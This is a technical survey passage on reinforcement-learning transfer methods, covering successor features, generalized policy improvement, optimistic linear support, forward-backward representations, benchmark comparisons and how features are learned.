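The distance bound suggests storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from all the stored ones. Barreto and colleagues' original paper proposes this rule, along with overwriting the nearest policy when memory runs out. But the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently their best policies behave. In the S and J environment, moving k from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the best policy, while moving it from 3 to 300 doesn't. Distance also depends on scale, so weights of (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart even though the same behaviour is best for both.

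A better approach is to find the weights at which the best policy changes. From S, each policy collects a fixed amount of each feature, so its value is a linear function of w. With weights (1, k), going left is worth 1.1 whatever k is, going right and then up is worth 0.9k, and going right and then taking "middle" is worth 0.63 + 0.63k. The best achievable value is the largest of these, so its graph against k is made of straight segments, each steeper than the last. The best policy changes only where two segments meet, at k ≈ 0.75 and k ≈ 2.33.

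In this environment, three policies are enough to include a best one for every non-negative setting of the weights, even though there are infinitely many such settings. A set that contains a best policy for every choice of weights is called a coverage set. The idea comes from research on agents with several objectives, where users disagree about how much each objective matters. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, show that finding policies for every choice of reward weights is the same mathematical problem, with features in place of objectives.

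GPI over a coverage set is optimal for any weights, because one of the stored policies is optimal for those weights and the improvement guarantee ensures that GPI does at least as well as every stored policy. The hard part is finding the set without training on every possible w.

### Optimistic linear support

Alegre and colleagues adapt optimistic linear support, an existing algorithm that chooses which weights to train on next. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so for two features they have the form (1 − x, x). The algorithm starts by training on each feature alone. In the S and J environment, that produces policies 1 and 2, which collect (1.1, 0) and (0, 0.9) from S. Their values are 1.1(1 − x) and 0.9x, which are equal at x = 0.55. A setting like this, where the best stored policy changes, is called a corner weight.

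The algorithm trains only on corner weights, because the stored policies fall furthest short of the optimum at one of them. Between two corners, the value of the best stored policy is a straight line. The best achievable value is a maximum of straight lines, so it can only bend upwards, and the gap between the two is widest at one end of the interval. With more features, the intervals become regions with flat sides, and the gap is widest at a corner of a region.

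At x = 0.55, both stored policies are worth 0.495. Training at that weight produces a policy that goes right and takes "middle", which is worth 0.63. Adding this policy creates two new corners, at x ≈ 0.43 and x = 0.7, which are the same two joins expressed in different units. Training at those corners finds nothing better than 0.63, so the algorithm stops. It has found the complete coverage set in five training runs, and GPI over the three policies now chooses correctly at (1, 1).

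When several corners are waiting, the algorithm starts with the one that has the highest upper limit on the gain, calculated from the tasks already solved. At x = 0.55, for example, those tasks establish that no policy collects more than 1.1 of the first feature or 0.9 of the second. No policy can therefore be worth more than 0.45 × 1.1 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the gain is at most 0.495. The algorithm is called "optimistic" because it uses this upper limit, which affects only the order of training.

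The number of training runs grows with the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of corners. Each run solves a full reinforcement learning problem, and a coverage set often contains many policies. The user can stop early and accept a known shortfall, or replace the list of policies with one network that takes w as an input.

Alegre and colleagues justify their restriction on the weights by noting that rescaling the reward doesn't change the best policy. This justifies making the weights add up to 1, but not ruling out negative weights. With weights (−1, −1), the best behaviour from S is to go right and then down, which is not in the set of three. A designer who may want to penalise a feature can add its negative as a separate feature, though this makes the problem larger.

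The experiments suggest that GPI is most useful while the set of stored policies is incomplete. In one experiment, a submarine on a small grid trades off the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After the algorithm had trained three policies, GPI over them already reproduced every other policy in the coverage set. In another, a simulated arm had features for its distance from four targets. GPI did significantly better than the single best stored policy until the fifth training run, by which point the algorithm had solved the problem. Two competing methods had not reached that level after three times as many runs. One chose weights at random, and the other repeatedly trained on the weights for which its current policies earned least, stopping once that minimum no longer rose. A low return is a weaker guide than the possible gain because it may only mean that there is little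 to earn.

The researchers then changed the arm's reward weights at random every 10,000 steps, without training the stored policies further. GPI over the policies from optimistic linear support always matched or beat the alternatives, while a standard deep Q-learning agent struggled to readjust after each change.

### When one policy per feature is enough

Under stronger assumptions, an agent can manage with far fewer policies. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, show that n policies can suffice for n features. Each feature must be either absent or present at a fixed strength, none may appear on the first step, and the agent must be able to collect each one without collecting the others. The dynamics must also be deterministic, because a random slip could make the agent collect a feature it should avoid.

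Alver and Precup build the set by training the agent once per feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. If the agent instead trained with weights of 1 for red items and 0 for green ones, it could pick up green items on its way, and its policy would do poorly on a task that penalised green. With the negative weights, each policy collects one feature and avoids the rest, so its ψ has a single non-zero entry. Alver and Precup prove that GPI over these n policies gets the highest total reward for every w.

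Policies 1 and 2 also collect one feature each, but GPI over them fails at (1, 1). The S and J environment violates the assumptions because its features vary in strength and "left" produces one of them on the first step. "Middle" is valuable because it yields a moderate amount of both features together, and an agent that has only learned to pursue them separately won't plan for it.

The theorem also adds up rewards without discounting, so collecting everything in 10 steps counts the same as collecting it in 40. Alver and Precup accept this because they think guaranteed optimality would generally require a policy for every possible w. Optimistic linear support shows that a finite set of policies is enough when the features and weights define a finite coverage set. Alegre and colleagues also tested the n-policy method on a four-room task with discounted rewards, where it did poorly. They attribute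 this to the missing discount in its guarantee.

### When the stored predictions are wrong

All of these results depend on accurate values, but GPI tends to select overestimates. It chooses the action with the highest estimated value under any stored policy, so if one policy's estimate is too high, that error can decide what the agent does. Storing more policies creates more chances for such errors. In their first experiments, Barreto and colleagues kept updating whichever ψ had just determined the agent's choice, so that an overestimate would not persist.

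Shrirao and colleagues provide some evidence of how much accuracy matters. Their full-gradient method's final error, measured as the squared mismatch between the two sides of ψ's recursive equation, was 5 to 46 times smaller than the standard method's. On a robot arm, the two methods collected almost the same total reward during training, about 85,300 and 84,100. In later tests on all the tasks they had learned, the full-gradient agent averaged 71.7 and the standard agent 38.7. Both used GPI, and the difference appeared mainly when they had to reuse older predictions. The mismatch is not the same quantity as ε, and each result averages only three runs, but the pattern is what one would expect from the 2ε/(1 − γ) penalty.

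Predictions can also become wrong, even if learned without error, when several agents work together and each applies GPI to its own stored policies. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (August 2026), Zhao and Li note that several recent multi-agent methods do this, and they prove that the resulting team can do worse than every joint policy it has stored.

Their counterexample has two agents and two stages. Each agent's reward depends on its own action and the current state, but their first actions together determine which of two states comes next. The best stored joint policy earns a total of 287. Agent 1 rates its first action at 134, assuming agent 2 will follow that policy. Agent 2 instead takes a different action, which it rates more highly, at 175. This sends the team to the other state, and agent 1 ends up with 93 and agent 2 with the 175 it expected, for a total of 268.

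A single agent can't have this problem, because changing its policy doesn't change its environment. In a team, each agent's environment includes the other agents, so when they change their behaviour, the agent's ψ no longer matches the dynamics it faces. A central controller that applied GPI to joint actions would earn 321 in this example, the highest possible total, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

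Zhao and Li describe a simpler rule that keeps the guarantee. In each state, the whole team switches to whichever stored joint policy has the highest value from that state. Since all the agents follow the same joint policy, the predictions for it remain correct. But the team can only do what some stored joint policy does, so it can't handle a new combination of individual goals. The agents can safely choose separately if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or their rewards. Each agent then has a single-agent problem, and the original theorem applies.

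In a grid world, two agents wanted the same region. When they chose separately, they earned 38.8 if they could not collide and 7.1 if they collided every time they aimed for the same cell. When they switched together, they earned about 31 in both cases. The drop from 38.8 to 7.1 overstates the effect of outdated predictions about teammates, though, because the penalty for collisions was not among the features, so no ψ could have predicted it.

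The same omission could make the safer rule fail. When the researchers added a stored joint policy that sent both agents into the contested region, the team switched to it and earned 7.1, even though it still had a policy worth 31.2. The guarantee for switching together holds for any dynamics, but only if the features account for the whole reward.

Zhao and Li also simulated traffic signals at 196 Manhattan intersections, where queues at one intersection back up into the next. With one set of weights for the whole city, separate choices scored 2,009 and switching together scored 1,993. With different weights at each intersection, separate choices scored 1,515 and switching together scored 1,527. Separate choices therefore did about as well as switching together, which has a guarantee, even though the traffic network violates the conditions under which separate choices are safe.

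A third method did better than both, scoring 2,165 and 1,650. It uses a small network, trained in advance on many settings of the reward weights, to choose which stored policy each junction should follow. It has no guarantee like GPI's, but in the two-agent grid world it came within half a point of the better fixed rule at every collision rate.

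## One network for every reward: universal and forward-backward representations

An agent can train a single network that takes the reward weights w as an input alongside the state, instead of storing a list of policies. This gives it a weight-conditioned policy, whose behaviour changes with w. The simplest version is the universal value function, which Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2015. This function, Q*(s, a, w), is the best return an agent can achieve under weights w after taking action a in state s. The agent trains on a sample of weights. Given a new w, it feeds w into the network and takes the action with the highest value.

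The method relies on the network generalizing correctly to weights between those it was trained on. In the environment with decision points S and J, the network learns from training on (1, 0) and (0, 1) that going right from S is worth 0.72 under one reward and 0.9 under the other. Under (1, 1) it is worth 1.26, which doesn't follow from those two numbers. GPI can evaluate old policies correctly under any new weights but, unlike the network, it makes no use of patterns in how the best policy changes with w.

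### Universal successor features

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, combined the two approaches. Their network outputs successor features and takes a policy code, z, as an extra input:

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

The code z is a list of reward weights, and it stands for the policy that is best under those weights. The agent follows that policy after action a, and w determines how much the resulting behaviour is worth. At S, for example, ψ for "right" is (0.72, 0) when z is (1, 0), (0, 0.9) when z is (0, 1), and (0.63, 0.63) when z is (1, 1).

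Setting z equal to the current weights w gives the value under w of the best policy for w, which is what the universal value function gives. The agent doesn't need a list of policies or a search. With weights (1, 1), an accurate network assigns "right" a value of 1.26, so the agent avoids the mistake that resulted from using GPI with policies 1 and 2.

Keeping z and w separate lets the agent apply GPI to any set of codes, by computing ψ for each code and scoring them all under w. It also lets the agent learn about policies it never follows. The usual update for ψ doesn't involve the reward, so after each step the agent can update ψ for any z, whatever weights it was acting on, using the action that the policy for z would take next. Borsa and colleagues' agent acts on a training task w and updates ψ for codes drawn at random around w.

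In their version of the GPI bound, choosing codes means trading off distance from the new weights against prediction error. The network's predictions tend to be accurate for the training codes, but those codes may be far away. Setting z to the new weights reduces the distance to zero, but the network may have had little training there.

They illustrate this with a traveller who likes coffee and food. The best coffee shop and the best restaurant each serve only one of the two, and finding places that serve both takes some time. One training task rewards only coffee and the other only food. An agent using GPI over the two resulting policies never looks for a place that serves both, for the same reason that it didn't go right at S under weights (1, 1). A universal network trained on the same two tasks, but with codes drawn from the whole range of preferences, quickly came close to the best return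 on about 50 mixtures.

A larger test used the three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, and then faced new weights, some of them negative, without further learning. Universal successor features did considerably better than ordinary universal value networks. But GPI over the four training codes worked better than setting z to the new weights, and adding the new code to those four sometimes made the results worse. Borsa and colleagues think this was very likely due to errors in ψ, which can produce falsely high values that GPI then selects. When they drew the practice codes from a wider range around each task, the agent that set z to the new weights improved and almost matched GPI.

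Both versions used the same training rewards, so the improvement came from practising more policies. A weight-conditioned agent with exactly the right w can therefore still act badly after the weights change, because its network is inaccurate at codes it rarely practised. Its earlier rewards still affect its behaviour because they determined which codes it rarely practised.

If the agent always sets z equal to w, it doesn't need every entry of ψ to be accurate. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) trained only the number ψ(s, a, z)·z and found that this improved performance, but the network no longer learns to evaluate its policies under other rewards.

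### Forward-backward representations

Universal successor features still need a list of features φ. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward (FB) representations, which do not need this list. FB representations directly compress the successor representation, the table of discounted counts of future visits to every state.

The agent learns from a dataset of recorded steps, in which ρ(s′) is the share of steps that involve state s′. One network, F, takes a state, an action and a code z. Another, B, takes a state that the agent might visit later. Both output d numbers, and training aims for

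M^z(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

where M^z(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π_z.

Now suppose that each visit to s′ earns a reward r(s′). The value of π_z is the sum of visits times rewards:

Q(s, a) = Σ M^z(s, a, s′) r(s′)

= F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′)

= F(s, a, z)·z_r

The code z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the dataset. It compresses the reward function into d numbers and doesn't depend on the policy.

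FB defines π_z as the policy that takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z)·z in each state s. If the agent sets z to z_r, then F(s, a, z)·z is the value of π_z under r, so π_z takes the highest-valued action in every state. Policy improvement therefore leaves π_z unchanged, which means π_z is optimal for r.

For each training update, the algorithm samples a step from s to s′, an unrelated state s⁺ and a code z. It adjusts the networks to move F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) towards γF(s′, a′, z)·B(s⁺), where a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′. It also raises F(s, a, z)·B(s′), because s′ is the state that came next. This is temporal-difference learning applied to visits instead of features. An extra term fixes the scale of B, since doubling F and halving B would leave the predicted visits unchanged. If the actions are continuous, a separate policy network learns to choose the action that maximises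 F·z.

When the agent is given a reward, either as a formula or as a sample of states labelled with rewards, it averages r(s)B(s) to get z and then takes the action that maximizes F·z. If the task is to reach a single goal state, z is B evaluated at the goal.

### How much "any reward" covers

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* proves that these policies are optimal for any reward if the factorisation is exact for every code. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that exact factorisation requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. An environment with 10,000 pairs would need codes of at least 10,000 numbers, so there would be no compression. In a continuous environment, d would have to be infinite.

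The S and J environment shows what goes wrong with a smaller d. Its four rewarded actions are "left", "up", "middle" and "down". Suppose they are equally common in the dataset and B only has to describe visits to them. With d = 4, B can give each action its own entry, and z lists the four rewards, each divided by 4. With d = 2, suppose B outputs the two features of each action, such as (1.1, 0) for "left" and (0.8, 0) for "down". If "down" has a reward of 1 and the other actions have none, z is (0.2, 0). With the best-fitting F, the agent then goes left and earns nothing, although going right and then down would earn 0.9. It goes left because z only shows that the first feature is valuable, and "left" has more of that feature than "down".

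Some nonzero rewards have the same code as a reward of zero everywhere. For example, a reward of 1.1 for "down" and −0.8 for "left" has the code (0, 0). Such rewards must exist whenever the code has fewer numbers than there are places to put a reward, and their predicted value is zero however large they are. This is one way to see why Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach can prove that, for any smaller d, errors in the predicted best values are arbitrarily large for some rewards. But their proof only establishes that such rewards exist, and they may not be ones anybody wants to use.

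Touati and colleagues had already noted that, with a finite d, exact optimality holds only for rewards that are weighted sums of B's outputs. F gives the successor features of a rescaled B. FB therefore has the same linear restriction as φ·w, but it learns the features and the predictions together. Increasing d widens the range of rewards without a separate rule for choosing features.

An agent can still behave optimally outside this range. Touati and colleagues describe a ring of n states in which the agent can move left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of its position, are enough to find the shortest way to any state, although no weighted sum of them equals a reward given only at that state. The closest weighted sum peaks at the goal and decreases with distance from it, which leads to the same behaviour.

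They also explain why a small d is more reasonable for long-run visits than for single steps. In a physical system, the next state is almost the same as the current one, so a table of single steps mostly shows each state leading to itself, which can't be compressed much. Over many steps, the starting point matters less, so the table becomes easier to compress.

Designers can make the problem easier by limiting the input to B. In some of the 2021 experiments, F received images while B received only the agent's position. This restricts the method to rewards that depend only on position, but those rewards no longer have to be linear in position.

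### A circular training target

Another difficulty is that F must predict the visits of π_z, which chooses its actions using F, so every change to F also changes the policy whose visits it must predict. The usual proof that value learning converges relies on each update shrinking the error by at least a factor of γ. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach show that the FB update doesn't have this property, and whether FB training converges remains an open problem. In a three-state environment, they found that FB's predicted visit ratios still had an error of 0.04 after 100,000 updates, although the policies differed only slightly from the optimal ones.

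Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts the visits of only the policy that collected the dataset, so F no longer takes z as an input. The agent encodes a reward as before and takes the action with the highest F(s, a)·z. In the same small environment, all the errors they measured fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 updates, though predicting a fixed policy is an easier problem.

Like a single ψ, one-step FB makes only one improvement to the policy that collected the data, but some rewards require several.

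### Training with no reward and training on random rewards

Zero-shot reinforcement learning means producing a good policy for a new reward without further training or planning. Di Ventura and colleagues distinguish two ways of preparing for it. In reward-free training, the agent learns predictions about given policies using an objective that contains no reward, as in one-step FB and the separate ψ that GPI uses for each policy. In pseudo reward-free training, the agent practises on random rewards that carry no information about the later tasks.

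Universal successor features and FB are both pseudo reward-free. Their datasets need no reward labels, but each random code z stands for a reward, and the policy π_z is trained to maximise that reward. Universal value functions also need rewards during training, because the best return is undefined without a reward.

The distinction affects what an agent has to do when it receives a reward. After pseudo reward-free training, the agent computes the code and feeds it to the network, and the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of policies the network represents. Di Ventura and colleagues call this instant extraction. Reward-free training doesn't link policies to rewards, so the agent has to search through the policies it has represented to guarantee optimality. One-step FB skips this search and therefore doesn't guarantee optimality.

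There is no agreed limit on how much searching a zero-shot method may do, so Di Ventura and colleagues treat being zero-shot as a matter of degree. Touati and colleagues reserve "truly zero-shot" for cases where the agent receives the reward as a formula, and call learning the reward from labelled samples few-shot.

FB is reward-agnostic in that its training doesn't use the later reward. But rewards still shape its training, because the codes drawn during training determine which policies it learns.

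### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the gap between the agent's policy and the best one into three parts, and bound the total loss with a term for each. Inference error arises when the agent can't recover the best policy exactly from its representation, for example because GPI searches only a limited set of policies. Reward error comes from replacing the true reward with one that the features can express. Approximation error is the difference between the learned predictions and the correct ones, due to limited data and network capacity.

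| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ψ with GPI | The best policy may not be in the stored set | The reward may not be a weighted sum of φ | Errors in each stored ψ |
| Universal successor features, z = w | None | The reward may not be a weighted sum of φ | Errors in one network across all codes |
| Forward-backward | Visits may not factor exactly into d numbers | No separate term | Errors in F and B across all codes |

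A method with a blank-looking entry can still face the difficulty in another form. FB makes no explicit assumption about the reward, so it has no reward error, but a small d produces inference error instead. This is why the reward for "down" fails in the earlier example.

Di Ventura and colleagues measured the three errors in a four-room grid with 104 cells, small enough to compute the correct answers. As they increased d, reward error disappeared for both methods that use φ, because the features divided the grid into ever smaller blocks. FB's inference error also fell. But approximation error grew for FB and universal successor features, which both had to generalise across a larger space of codes. GPI had smaller approximation errors, but its inference error grew because the same number of stored policies had to cover more possible rewards. Total error was similar for all three methods.

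Rewards unlike those used in training increase the approximation error of the universal methods. With GPI, the stored predictions remain as accurate as before, but the stored policies may not suit the new rewards.

### Benchmark results

In 2023, Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these methods. They compared FB with ten versions of universal successor features, each learning φ differently. The 13 tasks were set in four simulated environments: a maze, the two-legged runners Walker and Cheetah, and a four-legged robot called Quadruped. The agents learned from fixed datasets collected by exploration algorithms, mostly with d = 50. For each task outside the maze, they then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards.

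The reference score came from TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained separately on each task using the same data with rewards attached. FB reached 81% of that score on average, and 85% on data from RND, an exploration method that seeks out unfamiliar states. The best version of successor features reached 74%. A single pretrained agent came fairly close to separately trained ones, although the environments were small and deterministic.

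In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found that standard FB often predicted negative expected visits, which are impossible, and made other predictions that were far too large. They trace part of the problem to learning from a fixed dataset. The update uses the action that π_z would take in the next state, even if the dataset contains no example of it. If F overestimates that action, π_z is more likely to choose it, and the agent can't correct the estimate by trying the action.

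BREEZE bases these updates on the better actions in the dataset. Its more expressive policy network proposes several actions similar to those in the data, and the agent takes the one with the highest F·z. On the full RND data, BREEZE scored 693 on Walker and 725 on Quadruped, compared with 661 and 671 for FB. With only 100,000 recorded steps, the gap was much larger, at 525 against 264 on Walker and 474 against 176 on Quadruped. BREEZE did not score highest everywhere, and its policy takes more computation to run. The full-data scores also come from the best point in training, which a user could not identify without the test rewards.

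One-step FB outperformed FB in eight of ten domains, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach give the average improvement as 24% in their abstract and a factor of 1.4 in their results. Much of the gain comes from Quadruped, where the score rose from 246 to 645. On the same four Quadruped tasks, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues got 671 from ordinary FB with RND data, but only 222 with data from a different exploration method. The dataset and implementation can therefore matter as much as the algorithm.

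Researchers also call a network a "behaviour foundation model" if it learns many behaviours without task rewards and later adapts to a particular reward with little or no training. In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues trained such a network to control the whole body of a simulated humanoid. Their method combines FB with imitation of recorded behaviour, and the agent keeps interacting with the environment while it learns. A humanoid can move in far more ways than d numbers can describe, and imitation focuses the learning on movements like those in the recordings. The use of imitation fits Touati and colleagues' expectation that large problems would need some prior assumption about which tasks matter.

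### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Even with unlimited d, FB only covers objectives that add up a reward for each step. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and the objective is to use both actions equally often. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always takes it. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, so an even split is no better than any other.

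A sum of rewards gives every visit to a given state the same value, however many visits there have been. Such an objective always has an optimal policy that never acts at random, and FB's greedy rule produces policies of this kind. But exploring evenly, or matching the behaviour of a demonstrator who acts at random, may require a policy with the right amount of randomness.

In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) therefore add a bonus for randomness to every reward used in training. The policy for each code then gives better actions a higher probability instead of always taking the best one. The length of the code controls how random the policy is, from uniformly random at zero to almost deterministic near the maximum length of 1.

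With exact training, some code provably gives a policy that comes as close as desired to the best one for any objective that is a differentiable function of the agent's visits. The proof doesn't provide a formula for finding that code. In the experiments, the agent samples 1,024 codes, estimates the visits that each policy would produce, and chooses the policy that scores best on the objective. The agent needs no further training, but because it has to search, it can't produce the policy instantly.

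In a simple environment with continuous actions, soft FB scored 0.90 on exploration and ordinary FB scored 0.37. Both scored 0.99 on standard rewards. These results used a separate generative model to predict visits. Without it, soft FB's exploration score was 0.49, so the agent needed both suitable policies and a way to tell which one was best. On the benchmark robots, soft FB matched or exceeded ordinary FB's returns when the bonus for randomness was small. As with FB, the full guarantee requires codes with infinitely many entries in a continuous environment, so a practical version covers only some of these objectives.

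### When the dynamics change too

If the dynamics change, none of these methods can correct its predictions by changing z or w. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the weighted-sum idea to the dynamics by writing the probability of each next state as a weighted sum of dynamics features, with weights p. For example, a floor on which 80% of moves succeed is an even mixture of one where 65% succeed and one where 95% succeed.

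The agent learns a table τ for each state and action, with a row for every dynamics feature and a column for every reward feature. Its value estimate is

Q = p·τ(s, a, z, q)·w

p and w are the current task's dynamics and reward weights, while q and z are the ones for which the stored policy is best. If p equals q, the calculation is the same as ψ(s, a, z)·w. Otherwise, it uses the current dynamics only for the first step, because the later steps in τ are still based on q.

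The GPI bound therefore gains two terms for the mismatch in dynamics. Let κ be the mismatch between p and q, which is at most 2. One term is

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × κ‖z‖/(1 − γ)

and it is small if the library contains at least one task with similar dynamics and rewards. The other is

2/(1 − γ) × γφ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ)² × max κ

where max κ is the largest mismatch in the library. This term is needed because GPI can choose an action on the basis of any stored task, including one whose dynamics are badly wrong. Both terms vanish when all the stored dynamics match the current ones. They are very loose otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a largest mismatch of only 0.01 adds 18φ_max‖w‖ to the bound, although no policy can earn more than 10φ_max‖w‖.

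The experiments used a 3-by-4 grid with one good exit, one bad exit and a small penalty for every step, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The researchers trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty, and tested on 620, nearly all within the range covered in training. The robust successor features agent chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for a universal successor features agent trained on the same four combinations. The robust agent's value estimates also had less than half the average error, 0.063 against 0.131.

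The robust agent received the true p and w for every test, and the universal agent had no input for p, so the robust agent should have had some advantage. A version trained only on different dynamics, with the step penalty fixed, reached 91.3%, while one trained only on different penalties reached 86.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing how slippery the floor is. The dynamics-only version had the least accurate values of all, with an average error of 0.263, but its errors often left the ranking of the actions unchanged. Nikulski and colleagues gave the agent both sets of features in advance and left learning them to future work.

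## Where the features come from and what they leave out

The guarantees for successor features hold for a given list of features φ, and in most experiments so far researchers supplied that list in advance. A designer can write the features by hand, or a network can learn them, either from the rewards of many training tasks or from recorded steps without rewards. The choice matters because an agent can respond fully to a change in reward only if its features can express that change.

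### Features from designers and from training rewards

Hand-written features work well when the designer knows what later rewards will depend on. In the four-room experiment, Barreto and colleagues gave one agent four features, one for picking up each class of object and one for reaching the goal. These can express the reward of every task exactly.

Other agents in the experiment used features learned from the first 20 tasks. A Q-learning agent collected the data, and the researchers discarded 75% of the steps with zero reward, which would otherwise have dominated the data. They trained a network with 20 outputs, one for each task, to predict the reward on each step. Every output was a weighted sum of the same hidden units. The hidden units became φ, and the weights leading to each output became w for that task. From task 21 on, the agents kept the same φ and estimated a new w for each task.

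These agents also earned more than twice as much reward as policy reuse, and they seemed to reach good performance sooner than the agent with exact features. Barreto and colleagues think this may be because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave ψ something to predict on most steps. The network's task was easy, though, because its inputs listed the objects the agent had collected before and after each step, and the difference between the two lists is the object it had just picked up.

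Fitting rewards can recover only the span of the features, which is the set of rewards they can express, not the individual features. Suppose the true features are "red" and "ball", with weights 1 and 0.5. A network could learn their sum and difference, with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and predict the same rewards. The learned span depends on how rewards varied across the training tasks. If none of the 20 tasks had depended on an object's size, nothing in the procedure would have produced a feature for size.

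A feature that only copies the current reward is of little use once the reward depends on something else. One method described in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) also trains a second network to reconstruct the state from φ, so the features have to preserve details that aren't needed to predict the current reward.

### What a network learns from many random rewards

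*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) works out what happens to a network's internal features when the network has to predict returns for a great many random rewards. These features are the numbers in its last hidden layer. They describe states and are used to predict values, whereas φ describes single steps and is used to predict rewards.

Let Φ be a table of internal features with one row per state, and P the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a fixed policy. The network's prediction for random reward r^m is Φw^m, where w^m is a list of output weights. Temporal-difference learning on all the predictions at once changes Φ at the rate

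Σ (r^m + γPΦw^m − Φw^m)(w^m)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the predictions. The first bracket is the usual prediction error. Lyle and Rowland hold the output weights at random initial values. As the number of predictions grows, with the weights scaled down to match, the rate approaches

−(I − γP)Φ + Z

where I is the identity matrix and each column of Z is a random reward. Φ stops changing when it equals (I − γP)⁻¹Z. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ is I + γP + γ²P² + …, which is the successor representation. Each internal feature therefore ends up as the value function of a random reward.

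The successor representation amplifies some patterns of reward more than others. Take two rooms with two squares each. On every step, the policy moves to a random square in the same room with probability 0.9 and to a random square in the other room with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that is the same everywhere produces values 10 times as large as the reward. A reward of 1 in one room and −1 in the other produces values 3.6 times as large. If the 1 and −1 are on two squares of the same room, the values are no larger than the rewards, because after the first step the agent is equally likely to be on either square. Features built from random rewards therefore tend to vary much more between rooms than within them.

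In general, the features vary most along the leading directions of the successor representation, which are the patterns it amplifies most. They reflect the environment's dynamics more than they reflect any one reward. However, P describes the dynamics under a particular policy, so an earlier reward can still shape the features by shaping the policy. When Lyle and Rowland calculated features from one policy in a sequence of improving policies, the features fitted the values of later policies less well the further those policies were from the one used. The rewards also have to vary in every direction, because a pattern that appears in none of them does not appear in Z either.

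The result also assumes that there are far more predictions than features, and that the features of each state can change independently, unlike in a real network. It also matters that the output weights are fixed. In a related experiment with 20 predictions of a single value function, the researchers trained the output weights as well. One feature at first varied smoothly across a four-room grid, as the theory would suggest, but later settled into a pattern with abrupt changes between neighbouring squares.

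Lyle and Rowland also added predictions of random rewards to a deep Q-learning agent playing Atari games. The agent generally did well in games with rare rewards, especially Montezuma's Revenge, but was unstable in Seaquest. This fits their prediction that random rewards stop the features from shrinking to zero when the game gives no rewards, although game scores are only indirect evidence about the features. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) tested a similar idea on a larger scale. A network learned features from many automatically generated tasks, and a linear value function on top of those features then performed comparably to established Atari algorithms after about 4 million interactions with the game's reward.

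The learning algorithm also affects which features an agent learns. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that features trained by temporal-difference learning converge to leading directions of the transition matrix P, when suitable directions exist, and that training the same predictions in other ways can produce different features. Including the reward can also help. In *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) studied a representation related to the successor representation that includes the reward. It performed better than the successor representation in several settings, including some tests of exploration and transfer.

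### Representation collapse

An agent could try to learn φ and ψ together by reducing the error in ψ's recursive equation, which requires no rewards. But useless features can make this error zero. If γ is 0.9, φ is 1 on every step and ψ is 10 everywhere, the error is

φ + γψ − ψ = 1 + 9 − 10 = 0

Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, prove that a constant solution like this exists whenever φ = (1 − γ)ψ. In this solution, known as representation collapse, the predictions are accurate but every action has the same value. When the researchers trained an agent this way in a two-room grid, it performed poorly, and the average cosine similarity between its successor features approached 1, meaning that ψ pointed in nearly the same direction everywhere. Nikulski and colleagues note that their method could face the same problem if it had to learn its features.

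Chua and colleagues' remedy is to use the reward in two losses:

L_w = ½(r − φ·w)²

L_ψ = ½(r + γ max ψ(s′, a′, w)·w − ψ(s, a, w)·w)²

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Constant features can't make both losses zero if rewards differ between states. The first loss updates only w. The second updates ψ and also φ, because both use the same image encoder. The researchers found that learning got worse if the first loss could change φ too. When most rewards are zero, it can push φ towards zero.

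They tested the method on pairs of tasks, mostly in mazes, and erased the agent's stored experience at each switch between tasks. In the mazes, the agent trained on each task twice. Over five runs per experiment, the agent did as well as or better than a deep Q-learning agent and successor-feature agents that prevented collapse in other ways, such as reconstructing the image. In one test, two rooms were slippery, which made some of the agent's actions random. When at least 30% of actions there were random, the other successor-feature methods failed to learn the second task, while the new method still performed well. A separate decoder also recovered the true successor representation from the new method's ψ with consistently low error.

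Chua and colleagues argue that minimising the two losses also minimises the usual error in ψ. The losses alone can't guarantee this. If w is (1, 0), neither loss depends on the second entry of ψ, which the agent will need when the weights change to (0, 1). The decoder results suggest that the network learned useful predictions anyway, perhaps because all the entries share an encoder.

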